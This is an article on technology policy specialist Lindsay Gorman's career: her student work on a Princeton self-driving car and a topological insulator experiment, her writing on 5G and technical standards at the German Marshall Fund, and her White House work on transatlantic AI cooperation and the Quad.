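# Lindsay Gorman's career: from physics to the White House and the German Marshall Fund

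## Technical training: a self-driving car and an experiment in quantum physics

Lindsay Gorman is an American technology policy specialist who trained in physics. After earning degrees at Princeton and Stanford, she held policy posts in the Senate, the White House and the National Academy of Sciences, ran a consulting firm, and became a fellow at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a Washington think tank. She then advised the Biden White House on technology and national security, returned to GMF to lead its technology work, and testified to Congress. She has since left GMF, whose staff page for her listed her as a "former" managing director on 1 December 2026.

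Three institutions recur in Gorman's career. The German Marshall Fund (GMF) is a think tank and grant-maker that works on relations between the United States and Europe. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), where Gorman was a fellow and later headed a team, is GMF's initiative on autocratic states' interference in democracies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the president on science and technology.

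Gorman holds a bachelor's degree in physics from Princeton, magna cum laude, and a master's in applied physics from Stanford, according to *Lindsay Gorman Biography* (2023), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Lindsay Gorman*, a profile from around 2020 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists the same degrees and honours in nearly the same words. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither page dates the degrees, but a 2007 student engineering paper puts Gorman in Princeton's class of 2010. The Stanford years remain undated, and none of the biographies mentions a doctorate.

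### The Princeton car in the 2007 Urban Challenge

The engineering paper concerns a driverless car. In 2005, five robotic vehicles finished an off-road race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA concluded that off-road driving was a solved problem for military purposes and in May 2006 announced a harder contest, the Urban Challenge, according to *Prospect 12 (2007 Grand Challenge)* by the student group Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (PAVE). The cars had to merge, change lanes, park and cross intersections under ordinary traffic law, sometimes without GPS. The top prizes were worth $3.5 million.

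Gorman joined the Princeton team in her first year. In May, Princeton University's *Princeton team advances to next stage in 'urban challenge' competition* (2007) reported that the team leader, Professor Alain Kornhauser, credited about 20 students with helping the core group, including "two outstanding freshman recruits", Gorman and Derrick Yu. The team submitted its technical paper, *DARPA Urban Challenge* (Atreya, Cattle and colleagues, 2007), to DARPA on 1 June. The paper described a team of 20 undergraduates, 18 of whom, including Gorman, are listed as authors.

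The car was a 2005 Ford Escape Hybrid, a gift from Ford. The students had little money and relied mainly on cameras. They mounted one ordinary camera, three stereo cameras and a long-range radar facing forward, and two more cameras and a short-range radar facing the rear. They worked out the range they needed from the contest rules. A car merging into traffic had to recognise a ten-second gap, and at the 30 mph limit another vehicle covers about 134 metres in that time. The forward radar reached 150 metres, but its field of view was only 15 degrees, so the cameras had to cover what it missed on bends.

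A stereo camera photographs the same scene through lenses a known distance apart. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones, and the software used this shift to compute a depth for each point. It then looked for pairs of points at similar depth, with one roughly above the other. Such a pair belongs to something upright, and therefore to an obstacle, because points on a flat road do not line up vertically like this. Separate programs searched the images for other cars and for lane markings, which they detected with filters for white, yellow and the width of a painted line. The car detector used machine learning. The students gave it labelled photographs, and the algorithm selected the small image patches that best distinguished a car from everything else.

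The next stage, sensor fusion, merged these readings into a single picture of the surroundings. The cameras supplied each obstacle's position and the radar its velocity. The software tracked each obstacle under three assumptions: that it was stationary, that it was following a predictable course such as a lane, and that it was moving erratically. It then kept the assumption that best fitted the measurements. A navigation program chose among set behaviours, such as following a lane or queuing at an intersection, and produced a path with a time for each point. It planned the overall route by searching a map of the road network for the quickest way. If the car met an obstruction it could not get around, the program searched again without the blocked stretch.

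The last stage turned the path into steering and speed. The students defined two errors: *e*, the sideways distance between the path and the midpoint of the front wheels, and *l*, the distance along the path by which the car lagged behind its planned position. They set the wheel angle δ and the speed *v* by two rules:

δ = ψ + arctan(*k*ₑ*e* / *v*)

*v* = *k*ₗ*l* + *r*′

Here ψ is the car's heading relative to the path, *r*′ is the planned speed, and *k*ₑ and *k*ₗ are constants the team could tune. The ψ term lines the wheels up with the path, and the arctangent turns them towards it, more sharply when the car is far from the path or moving slowly. In the simplified model the students analysed, small heading and sideways errors die away exponentially. On the real vehicle the controller remained stable at moderate speeds, but at 14 metres per second, just above the contest's limit, the sideways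 error became unstable. The students planned to add a damping term.

The other tests also had mixed results. The stereo system detected an object as tall as a pedestrian more than 95 percent of the time from 3 to about 23 metres away, but it missed a 22-centimetre-high object at about 9 metres and beyond. The lane detector produced five false positives in 200 highway images.

DARPA officials inspected the car on 9 July. The students wrote on their blog, PAVE's *Urban Challenge*, that they completed about half of each run and showed most of the required behaviours. That was enough to reach the semifinal. Princeton University's *Princeton's self-driving car selected as semifinalist in DARPA competition* (2007) gives the number of semifinalists as 36, out of 89 entrants, while DARPA's later summary gives 35. According to PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, brake trouble at the semifinal kept the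 car from passing the basic emergency-stop test until minutes before the deadline, and Princeton was not among the 11 finalists.

Gorman's role is harder to establish. ITIF says she "programmed AI systems" for the car. ChinaFile's *Lindsay Gorman*, a profile on a website about China, specifies "computer vision AI systems", and GMF's *Technology + Innovation*, a later page, describes the work as "building machine learning systems for self-driving cars". The claim is plausible because the car did contain such systems, but Atreya and colleagues don't say who did which work. They also describe one car, and the contest documents don't support the plural "cars".

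Most of the biographies call Gorman a "computer scientist by training", although both of her degrees are in physics. In August 2007, Princeton Computer Science's *Princeton PAVE Team in DARPA Semi-Finals* (2007) included her among the "CS students" on the self-driving car team. The phrase reflects her work and the department's description of her as one of its students.

### The topological insulator experiment

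*Spatial Fluctuations of Helical Dirac Fermions on the Surface of Topological Insulators* (Beidenkopf, Roushan and colleagues, 2011) is Gorman's one journal article in physics. Published in *Nature Physics*, it examined how impurities disturb electrons on the surface of an unusual class of crystals.

A topological insulator conducts electric current on its surface but not in its interior. The energy of its surface electrons rises in direct proportion to their momentum, as it does for light, whereas in ordinary materials it rises roughly with the square of momentum. On a graph of energy against momentum, the allowed states therefore form two cones that meet tip to tip, and the energy at the meeting point is the Dirac energy. A surface electron's direction of travel also fixes the direction of its spin, its built-in magnetic orientation, so two electrons moving in opposite directions have opposite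 spins. This is the "helical" property in the paper's title. An electron that meets a non-magnetic defect cannot bounce straight back, because that would require reversing its spin, which the defect cannot do. This protection against backscattering does not prevent deflection at other angles.

Proposals to use these materials in quantum computing or spin-based electronics require control over the electrons near the Dirac energy. Experimenters add foreign atoms to the crystal to raise or lower the level to which electrons fill the available states, bringing it close to that energy. But the added atoms carry charge, and nearby charges were already known to make the filling level uneven in graphene, a sheet of carbon whose electrons also have cone-shaped energies. Nobody had yet established whether the same happened on a topological insulator, where the spin protection might have prevented it.

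The Princeton group used a scanning tunneling microscope that it had built itself. Boston College's *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy (STM)* explains that a sharp metal tip comes within several angstroms of a conducting surface (an angstrom is a tenth of a nanometer), and a scanner positions it with a precision finer than one angstrom. When the experimenter applies a voltage, electrons cross the gap by quantum tunneling. The increase in current for each small increase in voltage indicates how many electron states the surface has at that spot and at the corresponding energy. Repeating the measurement across the surface produces a separate map of these states for each energy.

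Beidenkopf and colleagues used crystals of bismuth telluride and bismuth selenide, some with added nonmagnetic calcium and some with added magnetic manganese. They split the crystals in ultrahigh vacuum to expose a clean surface and measured it at four degrees above absolute zero (4 K). At that temperature, an electron's thermal energy is about a third of a millielectronvolt (meV), far smaller than the shifts they were looking for.

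Electrons that scatter off a defect leave ripples in the map, and the pattern of the ripples shows which changes of direction occur. Well above the Dirac energy, the patterns matched what theory predicts for electrons protected against backscattering. They were also nearly identical for calcium and manganese, which is surprising because manganese atoms are magnetic and can reverse an electron's spin. According to the paper's supplement, however, an electron that returns with its spin reversed does not interfere with the incoming one, so it leaves no ripple. The similar patterns therefore show that magnetism left the overall arrangement of spins intact, but they don't rule out that the manganese atoms sent some electrons straight back.

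The results were different closer to the Dirac energy. The whole set of energy levels, including the Dirac energy, shifted up or down from one spot to the next. The Dirac energy's values followed a bell curve 20 to 40 meV wide, depending on the added element and its concentration, and varied over distances of a few tens of nanometres. The group traced the shifts to charged atoms below the surface. If an experimenter set the filling level to the average Dirac energy, the surface would break up into puddles, some with a surplus of electrons and others with a shortage.

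The group checked this with a second measurement. Because energy is proportional to momentum on the cone, a shift Δ*E* in the local Dirac energy should change the momentum of electrons at a given energy by an amount Δ*q*, with

Δ*E* = *v* Δ*q*

where *v* is the slope of the cone. The group divided a map into regions of high and low Dirac energy, analysed the ripples in each separately, and found a momentum difference of about 0.01 per angstrom. For the slope they had 1.3 electronvolt-angstroms. The product of these two figures is 0.013 electronvolts, or 13 meV, yet the paper has about 16. Rounding probably accounts for the gap: a momentum difference of 0.0123 would give 16 meV and would still appear in print as 0.01. Either value is of the right order for a bell curve 20 to 40 meV wide, given that it measures the distance between the two halves of the curve and not the full spread.

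A calculation borrowed from graphene theory also gave 16 meV. Its inputs were the density of charged defects, which the group estimated by counting those visible in the top layer of bismuth atoms, and the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the crystal screens electric charge. This agreement deserves less weight because the group used a dielectric constant of 30, although the published value for bismuth selenide is 113. They chose the lower value because a surface has crystal on only one side and the samples were heavily doped. These reasons are sensible, but the predicted shift is inversely proportional to the constant, so using 113 would have given a little over 4 meV.

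The puddles did not trap the electrons. Electrons confined to a patch about 20 nanometres across would have had energy levels roughly 70 meV apart, which the microscope could easily have resolved. The group saw no such levels and calculated from this that at least 92 percent of the electrons passed through the uneven landscape. The surface's protection against backscattering does not make it immune to stray charge, so work near the Dirac energy requires cleaner crystals.

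The publication record for the paper by Beidenkopf and colleagues lists Gorman fourth of eight authors, with Princeton's physics laboratory as her affiliation. In experimental physics, the first author usually leads the work and the last usually heads the laboratory, so her place in the middle suggests that she contributed but did not lead. The preprint does not describe each author's contribution. Because her affiliation is Princeton and not Stanford, she probably did the work as an undergraduate or shortly afterwards.

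In an older staff biography, GMF credits Gorman with "pioneering experiments on topological insulators, which she published in *Nature Physics*". The word "pioneering" is partly justified. The team explored behaviour near the Dirac energy that earlier microscope studies had not reached, and theirs was the first such study to compare magnetic with non-magnetic impurities. But several groups, including Princeton's own, had already published microscope work on the surfaces of topological insulators, and Gorman was a junior member of the team. ITIF's earlier wording, that she "published a Nature Physics paper on topological insulators", is more accurate.

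Descriptions of her profession also became more specific. ChinaFile describes her as "a physicist and computer scientist by training", while the later GMF and USCC biographies call her a "quantum physicist". The subject of the 2011 paper justifies adding "quantum", as long as "by training" keeps its ordinary meaning, which here is two degrees and a share in one published experiment. The only other scientific item under her name is a 2012 talk to the American Physical Society, Beidenkopf, Roushan and colleagues' *Visualizing the inhomogeneous response of Dirac surface states to bulk disorder*, in which the same eight people presented the same experiment.

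## Early policy posts and the emerging technologies fellowship

### Posts before the German Marshall Fund

Before joining the German Marshall Fund, Gorman held four policy posts and ran a consulting firm. Nearly everything public about this work comes from short biographies, which name the posts but do not date them. Her Princeton class graduated in 2010 and she was publishing for the fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy by March 2019, so most or all of the posts fall between those years. Their order is also uncertain.

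Gorman's main ASD report, *A Future Internet For Democracies* (Gorman, 2020), appeared in October 2020. Its biography of her describes "over a decade in government and industry". Someone who left Princeton in 2010 could reach that figure only by counting almost every year since, including the time at Stanford, or by adding student work.

Gorman's tasks are clearest at the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the US government. According to ITIF, she supported the academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control in "track II" talks on nuclear and cyber security with Chinese and Russian experts. In track II talks, scientists, scholars and former officials do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that diplomats could not raise without seeming to commit to them. USCC lists her as a fellow with the committee. "Supported" suggests that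 she was on the staff, not a member, and neither biography gives a specific meeting, year or result.

Much less is known about her first spell at OSTP. Several biographies from the fellowship years list it without a title or a task, and the 2023 USCC biography, which describes her later work there under Biden, omits it. USCC calls her a "technology adviser" to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while the earlier biographies mention only that she worked in his office. According to ITIF, she wrote "bipartisan legislation" in this period, as well as policy guidance on subjects including cyber warfare, driverless cars, financial regulation and disease surveillance. ITIF does not specify which subject belonged to which post, and it names no bill, so readers cannot check the claim about legislation against the congressional record.

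Gorman was also an adjunct fellow, usually a part-time position, in the technology policy programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She founded Politech Advisory, which advised start-ups and venture capital firms in AI and financial technology, and was its chief executive and managing director. The biographies give neither the firm's clients nor its size. Some biographies, including Lawfare's, say that she "has developed cybersecurity tools in Silicon Valley". ChinaFile makes the weaker claim that she worked with cybersecurity companies there, which could describe consulting.

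### The fellowship at ASD

Gorman's career is better documented from 2019, when she began to publish under her own name. Her earliest dated work in a listing by the Alliance for Securing Democracy is a *Foreign Policy* article of 19 March 2019, written with Matt Schrader. She was a fellow for emerging technologies at the alliance and may have joined somewhat before the article appeared.

Gorman and Schrader argued in the article that US technology firms were lending expertise, technology and respectability to Chinese surveillance companies such as SenseNets, "wittingly or otherwise", as the Alliance for Securing Democracy put it in a notice of the article. A month earlier, a Dutch researcher had disclosed that SenseNets, a security contractor, had left a facial recognition database unprotected on the internet. The database tracked more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, where China holds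 Uyghurs in re-education camps. China Digital Times, a website that follows the Chinese internet, noted that SenseNets claimed a partnership with Microsoft and that Microsoft denied it.

Her other subjects that year included deepfakes, online harms and NATO. At a NATO conference in April, she argued that member states were constantly catching up with autocratic governments that used new technology to interfere in democracies, according to a dispatch by the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2019). In December she proposed that NATO members count 5G spending towards their defence spending goal of 2 percent of national output, according to the Alliance's *Securing Democracy Dispatch*. *A Silicon Curtain is Descending*, a German Marshall Fund essay on the thirtieth anniversary of 1989, discussed the belief, common after the fall of the Berlin Wall, that more connection would bring more freedom.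 In her later writing on networks, she largely argues that whether they bring more freedom depends on who builds them and who sets their rules.

Two other roles overlapped with the fellowship. Gorman consulted on 5G for Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but the biographies do not describe what she produced for it. She was also an "expert contributor" on international technology standards to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to draft a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace. The commission published its findings in March 2020.

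### 5G as a security question

In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Nextgov republished in January 2020 as *5G Is Where China and the West Finally Diverge*, Gorman argued that the public and governments were overlooking a security problem. Most people thought 5G was a faster version of their existing phone service, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic treated the dispute over Chinese equipment mainly as a trade matter.

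Gorman first argues that the manufacturers Huawei and ZTE had unclear ownership and close ties to the Chinese government, and that Chinese law required them to hand over data or disrupt networks if the Communist Party demanded it. China could therefore use their equipment to collect personal and corporate data, or hide switches in it that would cripple Western networks in a war. The threat of such an attack alone would give China leverage in peacetime.

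Huawei's low prices made the problem worse. Gorman cited a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that the company had received as much as $75 billion in state support, which helped it undercut Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. With its lower prices, Huawei then benefited from the European Union's reluctance to reject a supplier for its nationality. Gorman compared this with Europe's reliance on cheap Russian natural gas. Europeans often dismissed American warnings about that reliance as self-serving because American firms also wanted to sell them gas.

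The suspicion had less basis with 5G, since no US company competed with Huawei in network equipment. But President Trump had revived it by dropping sanctions against ZTE in 2018 to help his trade negotiations with China, and by later hinting that he might relax the restrictions on Huawei in the same way. European officials could not tell whether the US government considered Huawei a danger or was using it as leverage in trade talks. Gorman concluded that the United States and Europe had to treat 5G as a common security problem and devise a shared solution.

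Gorman's main example of misconduct by Huawei is a 2019 US indictment, which alleged that the company pressed employees to steal trade secrets from T-Mobile and that one of them left with a robotic arm in his bag. That bears on Huawei's honesty, but it isn't evidence of network sabotage, and the essay gives no case of a hidden switch. Her argument depends on what China could make Huawei do, which may be reason enough for a government choosing equipment it will keep for many years. The headline is also more certain than the text, in which Gorman wrote that 5G "may mark" the point of divergence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy kept that qualification in its summary.

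### Technical standards and the case for coordination

A technical standard is an agreed set of rules that lets equipment from different makers work together. Gorman's ASD report describes 5G as a set of such rules, specifying which radio frequencies carry information and how phones, antennas and base stations pass it on. Companies work out most of the detail in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which brings together seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets performance targets and formally adopts many of the resulting standards.

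*The U.S. Needs to Get in the Standards Game* (Gorman, 2020), an essay for the legal and security website Lawfare, opens with a 2016 dispute in 3GPP. Radio links corrupt some of the data they carry, so a transmitter adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver find and repair errors. Members had to choose a method for 5G. In the first vote, they adopted one developed by the American company Qualcomm, with support from the Chinese firm Lenovo. Lenovo then faced an outcry in China, where a rival method from Huawei, polar coding, had become a symbol of national pride. When members voted on a second part of the standard months later, Lenovo switched to polar coding, which won. Lenovo's founder later wrote that Chinese companies "should be united".

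The episode shows that nationalist pressure can change how a company votes. It is weaker evidence of state direction, because the pressure Gorman describes came from the public, and she does not argue that polar coding was technically the worse choice. Huawei also won only part of the standard.

Gorman gave two reasons why such votes matter, and the first was licensing revenue. Anyone who builds to a standard has to license the patents it includes. Qualcomm, for example, earned $5.2 billion this way, more than a fifth of its revenue. A country that barred Huawei from its networks would still pay to use Huawei's patents.

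Her second reason is that a standard can influence how governments use a technology. The ITU had adopted a design for smart street lights, proposed by ZTE and China Mobile, that allowed for added video monitoring. A draft standard on facial recognition reportedly called for databases that recorded people's race and skin colour. In September 2019 Huawei submitted "New IP", a plan to replace the basic protocol that carries data across the internet. Gorman warned that it would let governments divide the network into separable "islands" and silence individual users with a "shut-up command". The street-light design permits cameras but does not require them. ITU standards are binding only if a country writes them into its own law, though they can still matter to a government that buys a system ready-made. New IP would have gone much further than the street-light design, but it was only a proposal.

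She argued that China coordinated its ministries, companies and universities to win these contests, while the United States left them to private firms. In her view, the American approach had worked when American companies dominated the internet, but she doubted that it still would. She also cited the Solarium Commission's warning about "losing the international standards race". She had advised the commission on standards, so its warning is not independent support for her view.

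Gorman wanted democracies to act together partly because the United States could not offer an alternative to Huawei by itself. It had no maker of mobile network equipment with a significant market share, so any replacement would have to come from Sweden, Finland or South Korea. Joint action would also look less like American protectionism or a bilateral dispute with China. In the Lawfare essay, she asked allies to share information about what China was seeking in each standards body, oppose standards that threatened civil liberties, and propose their own in areas such as the security of connected devices and limits on state access to personal data.

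The ASD report of October 2020 turned this into 47 recommendations. It divides the future internet into infrastructure, applications, and the rules that govern both. It argues that Western governments had concentrated on espionage through the infrastructure. A supplier that builds a city's network is well placed to then sell it cameras, policing software, and training in how to use them. In one of the report's cases, a Brazilian state official promoted a $100 million police command centre in a Huawei video called "Using Technology to Anticipate Crime".

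Gorman proposed that the "D10", a group of ten democracies suggested by Britain, monitor the main standards bodies, consult before important meetings and work to place candidates from democracies in leadership posts. She also recommended that the US government have a technology directorate at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, and a director for the future internet who would also hold a post at OSTP.

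The report's most prominent figure is that 3GPP had 174 members based in China and 93 from the United States. This comparison is less telling than it looks, because 3GPP works largely by consensus and, as Gorman acknowledged, the United States had more members than China in the ITU. She also proposed a coalition as the remedy, so it would be more useful to compare China with the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and India combined. The report puts the Chinese share of patents essential to 5G at 36 percent, but in a note to the executive summary, the Alliance for Securing Democracy concedes "some dispute" about how to measure patent strength. The Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021) cited the report eight months later.

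### Objections and later evidence

Several specialists thought that governments might do more harm than good. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) argued that the open, voluntary and industry-led standards system was a source of American strength because it turned good engineering into influence, and that Washington would weaken its own advantage if it damaged that system in the name of security. Sheehan and Feldgoise, in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), saw danger both in China's growing involvement and in an American overreaction that could undermine the standards bodies.

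Others questioned the size of the threat. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) found that the risks were "often more asserted than they are demonstrated". The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) argued that well-engineered products are the most likely to win global adoption, and so recommended better support for the US technology sector.

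Gorman wrote before these critics, but her texts partly answer them. She did not want governments to take over. In the Lawfare essay, she asks them to separate the areas where companies can keep leading from those that need national and international coordination, and the ASD report rejects "authoritarian mimicry". But she gave no test for telling these areas apart, which is what the disagreement is about. Coordination against a proposal like New IP would leave most of the existing system alone. If allied governments also began to organise votes on error-correcting codes, they would be doing what she criticised in China.

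Later evidence supports Gorman's account of the trend better than her account of the danger. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* found that China had become the most active participant in the two largest general standards organisations, while American engagement had levelled off or declined. However, China shelved New IP after fierce opposition from Western governments, according to Tews and Hogg's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (2025), although DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) maintains that the idea survives in ITU study groups. This outcome supports Gorman's view that joint resistance works, and suggests that large delegations and a few chairmanships could not overcome strong opposition from other governments.

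In her last publications as a fellow, Gorman shifted her focus from networks to the data they carry. In May 2021, when Just Security still listed her as a fellow, she and Amber Frankland called on Congress to push companies to disclose hacks, building on a recommendation from the ASD report. That August, Gorman (2021) described in *China's Data Ambitions* how China combined national planning, strict retention of data at home and exports of data-based technology in order to lead in AI.

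## Adviser in the Biden White House

### Title, office and dates

Gorman probably joined the White House in the summer of 2021. On 25 May, Just Security's author page still listed her as a fellow at GMF's Alliance for Securing Democracy. The author note on her 14 August essay about China's data ambitions referred to the fellowship in the past tense and included a disclaimer that the essay did not reflect the views of her "current employer", which it did not name.

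Records of a webinar on 27 October 2021 confirm the post. The transcript from Brookings (2021), a Washington think tank, lists her as a "Senior Policy Advisor", while the moderator introduced her as "Senior Advisor for Technology Strategy" at OSTP. Inside U.S. Trade's *White House adviser*, a trade press report on the event, also places her at OSTP. "Senior adviser", used in her later biographies, is a fair shortening of her title.

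Gorman's position was probably a staff rank, not a leadership post. A staff list from OSTP (2023), compiled after she had left, gives seven people a title that includes "Senior Policy Advisor". Assistant directors had named portfolios, one of which covered cybersecurity and AI. The office also relied heavily on people on loan from other agencies or on fellowships with outside funding. Bravender and Brugger (2022), in *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office*, counted 140 people on its roster in May 2022, although OSTP had only 22 full-time employees in 2021. Gorman's biographies do not specify how she was employed.

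Her work at the National Security Council (NSC) is less certain. GMF says she worked at both OSTP and the NSC but gives no separate title or dates for the NSC, and neither account of the webinar mentions her working there. A role spanning the two offices would fit her 2020 proposal for a director with posts at both.

There was no announcement of her departure. The German Marshall Fund's *Media Quote* page, which lists its experts' press appearances, has an entry for Gorman dated 29 July 2022, for a *Financial Times* article on chipmaker subsidies. She had apparently returned to the fund by then, so her government service lasted at most about 14 months. Some results that people associate with her programmes came later.

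### The AI workstream of the Trade and Technology Council

The United States and the European Union set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 to coordinate their policies on trade and technology. Its ten working groups covered subjects including semiconductors and investment screening, and AI had its own subgroup.

The EU and the United States were taking different legal approaches to AI. The EU was preparing a binding law, the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. Gorman (2023) explained to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *European Approaches and Transatlantic Opportunities for Emerging Technology Competitiveness* that the draft banned a few uses and required checks before sale for high-risk products such as medical devices. It also required transparency from chatbots and left most other systems unregulated. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and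 Technology also published a risk-based framework, but it was voluntary for companies.

The workstream dealt with the terms and tests that any AI rule needs, binding or not, rather than trying to merge these laws. American and European officials who agree that AI must be fair can still reach opposite verdicts on the same software if they test for bias differently. Suppose a bank's model rejects creditworthy men and women at the same rate, but approves a larger share of men because a larger share of the men who applied were creditworthy. The model would pass a test that compares wrongful rejection rates but fail one that compares approval rates.

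Ministers from the two sides first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. In a joint statement, they declared that AI could threaten "shared values and fundamental freedoms" if people misused it or developed it irresponsibly, and said they intended to build trustworthy systems. At the Brookings webinar four weeks later, Gorman said officials would discuss tools for measuring accuracy and reducing bias, and look at AI methods that protect privacy. The two sides had also agreed that social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour, was contrary to democratic values. That agreement required little of either side, since Gorman described the systems as pilots in authoritarian jurisdictions.

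In December 2022, the two sides published their main product, a joint roadmap on evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks. It covered shared terminology, measurement tools, categories of harm and coordination on technical standards. The subgroup also produced a joint analysis of AI's effects on labour. By June 2023, American and European officials were drafting a voluntary code of conduct to cover the period before legislation took effect, and Gorman expected it to contribute to parallel talks among the G7 countries.

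GMF says Gorman "founded and led" this workstream. In 2023 she described her role more exactly, saying she was "part of the team" that set up the council and "served as the US lead" for its work on AI. A joint body has a lead on each side, so "led" can apply only to the American half. Her remarks at Brookings show that she knew the work in detail and could speak for the administration about it, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it. The roadmap appeared about five months after GMF listed her among its experts again, so she may have started that work in government but did not finish it there.

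Outside observers doubted early on that the council would achieve much. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford, spoke on the same panel as Gorman a month after the council's first meeting. She welcomed the council but saw many aspirations and "not yet a lot of decisions made", though few decisions were possible so soon. By 2023 critics had a stronger complaint, that the council's output was slow and non-binding.

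Gorman replied that a new international bureaucracy takes time to build even when leaders on both sides want it, and that the working relationships, or "connective tissue", were valuable in themselves. She also noted that the EU and India had copied the format. Her point about time is reasonable for a body less than two years old. The EU and India's copying shows that governments liked the format, but not that it changed how anyone built or regulated AI. She gave no example in her testimony of a regulator or company adopting a test because of the roadmap, which would be better evidence.

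In the same testimony, she asked Congress to fund the council for five to ten years to insulate it from "changing political winds". Its ministers met for the last time under Biden in April 2024. In 2025, the Trump administration pursued its trade disputes with the EU through direct tariff negotiations rather than through the council.

### Technology in the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal

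Biden announced the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal at his first Summit for Democracy, in December 2021. It combined foreign aid and diplomacy in five areas: independent media, corruption, democratic reformers, elections and technology. The technology part was called "Advancing Technology for Democracy". In its biography of Gorman, GMF calls her the "principal architect" of this part and lists three multilateral efforts within it, on export controls, privacy-preserving AI and "democracy-affirming technologies".

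Export controls are legal limits on selling particular goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments designed many of them to keep civilian technology out of weapons programmes. Uranium is the standard example. Officials can set a threshold for it because enrichment above a certain level makes it usable in a bomb. Surveillance technology has no such threshold, since the same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick a dissident out of a crowd. Gorman (2024), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, later argued that human rights abuses therefore fell outside the traditional system of controls. The initiative aimed to make likely abuse a reason to refuse an export licence. The United States began it with Australia, Denmark and Norway, and needed partners because a government that cannot buy a surveillance system from one country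 can often buy it from another. But the partners committed themselves only to a voluntary code, so each still decided its own licences.

Privacy-preserving AI tries to learn from sensitive data without collecting it in one place. Suppose two hospitals want to train a model that detects a rare cancer in scans, but neither may hand over its patients' records. In one method, federated learning, both start with the same model. Each trains a copy on its own scans and sends back only the adjusted parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A central server averages them, giving more weight to the hospital with more scans:

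*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parameters from the two hospitals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of scans. If the first hospital has 1,000 scans and the second 3,000, the second counts for three quarters of the average. The server returns the new model to both hospitals, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. The scans never leave the hospitals. But the parameters can still reveal something about individual patients, so engineers may add random noise to them, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

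The method had political appeal because it offered a way to compete with countries that collect data on a large scale. Gorman had ended her August 2021 essay by urging democracies to develop "frameworks around data" that reflected their values, and had suggested joint investment in research. The American programme took a similar approach a few months later, when the United States and Britain announced joint prize competitions for privacy-enhancing technology.

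"Democracy-affirming technologies", the loosest of the three categories, covers tools that support democratic values by design. Gorman's 2023 testimony gives two examples, privacy-preserving AI itself and content authenticity frameworks, which let viewers check where an image or video came from. The idea behind this kind of work, as she had explained at Brookings, is that democracies should say what they stand for as well as what they oppose. But the label describes a purpose, and the same technique can serve a different one. For example, a police state could use federated learning to train a better face recognition system across several cities.

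The timing and subject matter fit the claim that Gorman shaped this agenda. She was at OSTP six weeks before the summit, and the Brookings moderator described her as "very focused" on keeping new technologies consistent with democratic values. But the description "principal architect" comes only from the biographies. Gorman began her 2023 and 2024 testimony by summarizing her White House work, and she did not mention the initiative in either summary. Presidential initiatives also pass through many offices, so a single architect would be hard to identify even with the internal papers.

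The biographies' broadest claim, that she "crafted US technology competition and national security strategy", needs similar caution. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was the public author of that strategy. In 2021 he set out its four parts: investment in American technology, scientific talent, protection of technological advantages, and cooperation with allies. Gorman's documented work was mostly on cooperation with allies. A biography on the website of another think tank, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, uses the more modest "helped craft".

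### The Quad's technology work

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Its leaders had a working group on critical and emerging technologies. On 24 September 2021, according to the Atlantic Council, the White House published the Quad's principles for how technology should be designed, governed and used.

At Brookings, Gorman listed the practical projects that accompanied the principles. A Quad Fellowship would support 100 graduate students a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. New contact groups on AI and advanced communications would help the four governments coordinate on technical standards, including research done before a standard is written. The governments also started a "track 1.5" dialogue on Open RAN between officials and people from outside government. Open RAN lets radio equipment from different makers work together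 in a mobile network, so an operator can replace one supplier without replacing the whole system and can more easily avoid depending on a company such as Huawei. The standards groups and the Open RAN talks both addressed problems Gorman had written about as a fellow.

In her 2023 testimony, Gorman also said that she led the American delegation in the working group's effort on "horizon scanning", the search for early signs of technologies that governments may soon have to deal with. GMF's biographies can be read as saying that she led the Quad's technology initiatives, but the narrower role she described is more plausible for an adviser at her level.

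Tanvi Madan, who directed Brookings' India project, thought the Quad was well suited to this work because its members had relevant industries, resources to contribute and a shared wariness of China that made them ready to act. But she noted that the Quad largely avoided data governance, the regulation of online platforms and export controls, and that its success would depend on sustaining momentum and involving companies. Andrew Imbrie of Georgetown University considered it another weakness that research ties and investment in AI ran mostly between the United States and each of the other members. India, for example, produced a great deal of AI research but collaborated on it much less than Australia or Japan did.

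### One coalition or several

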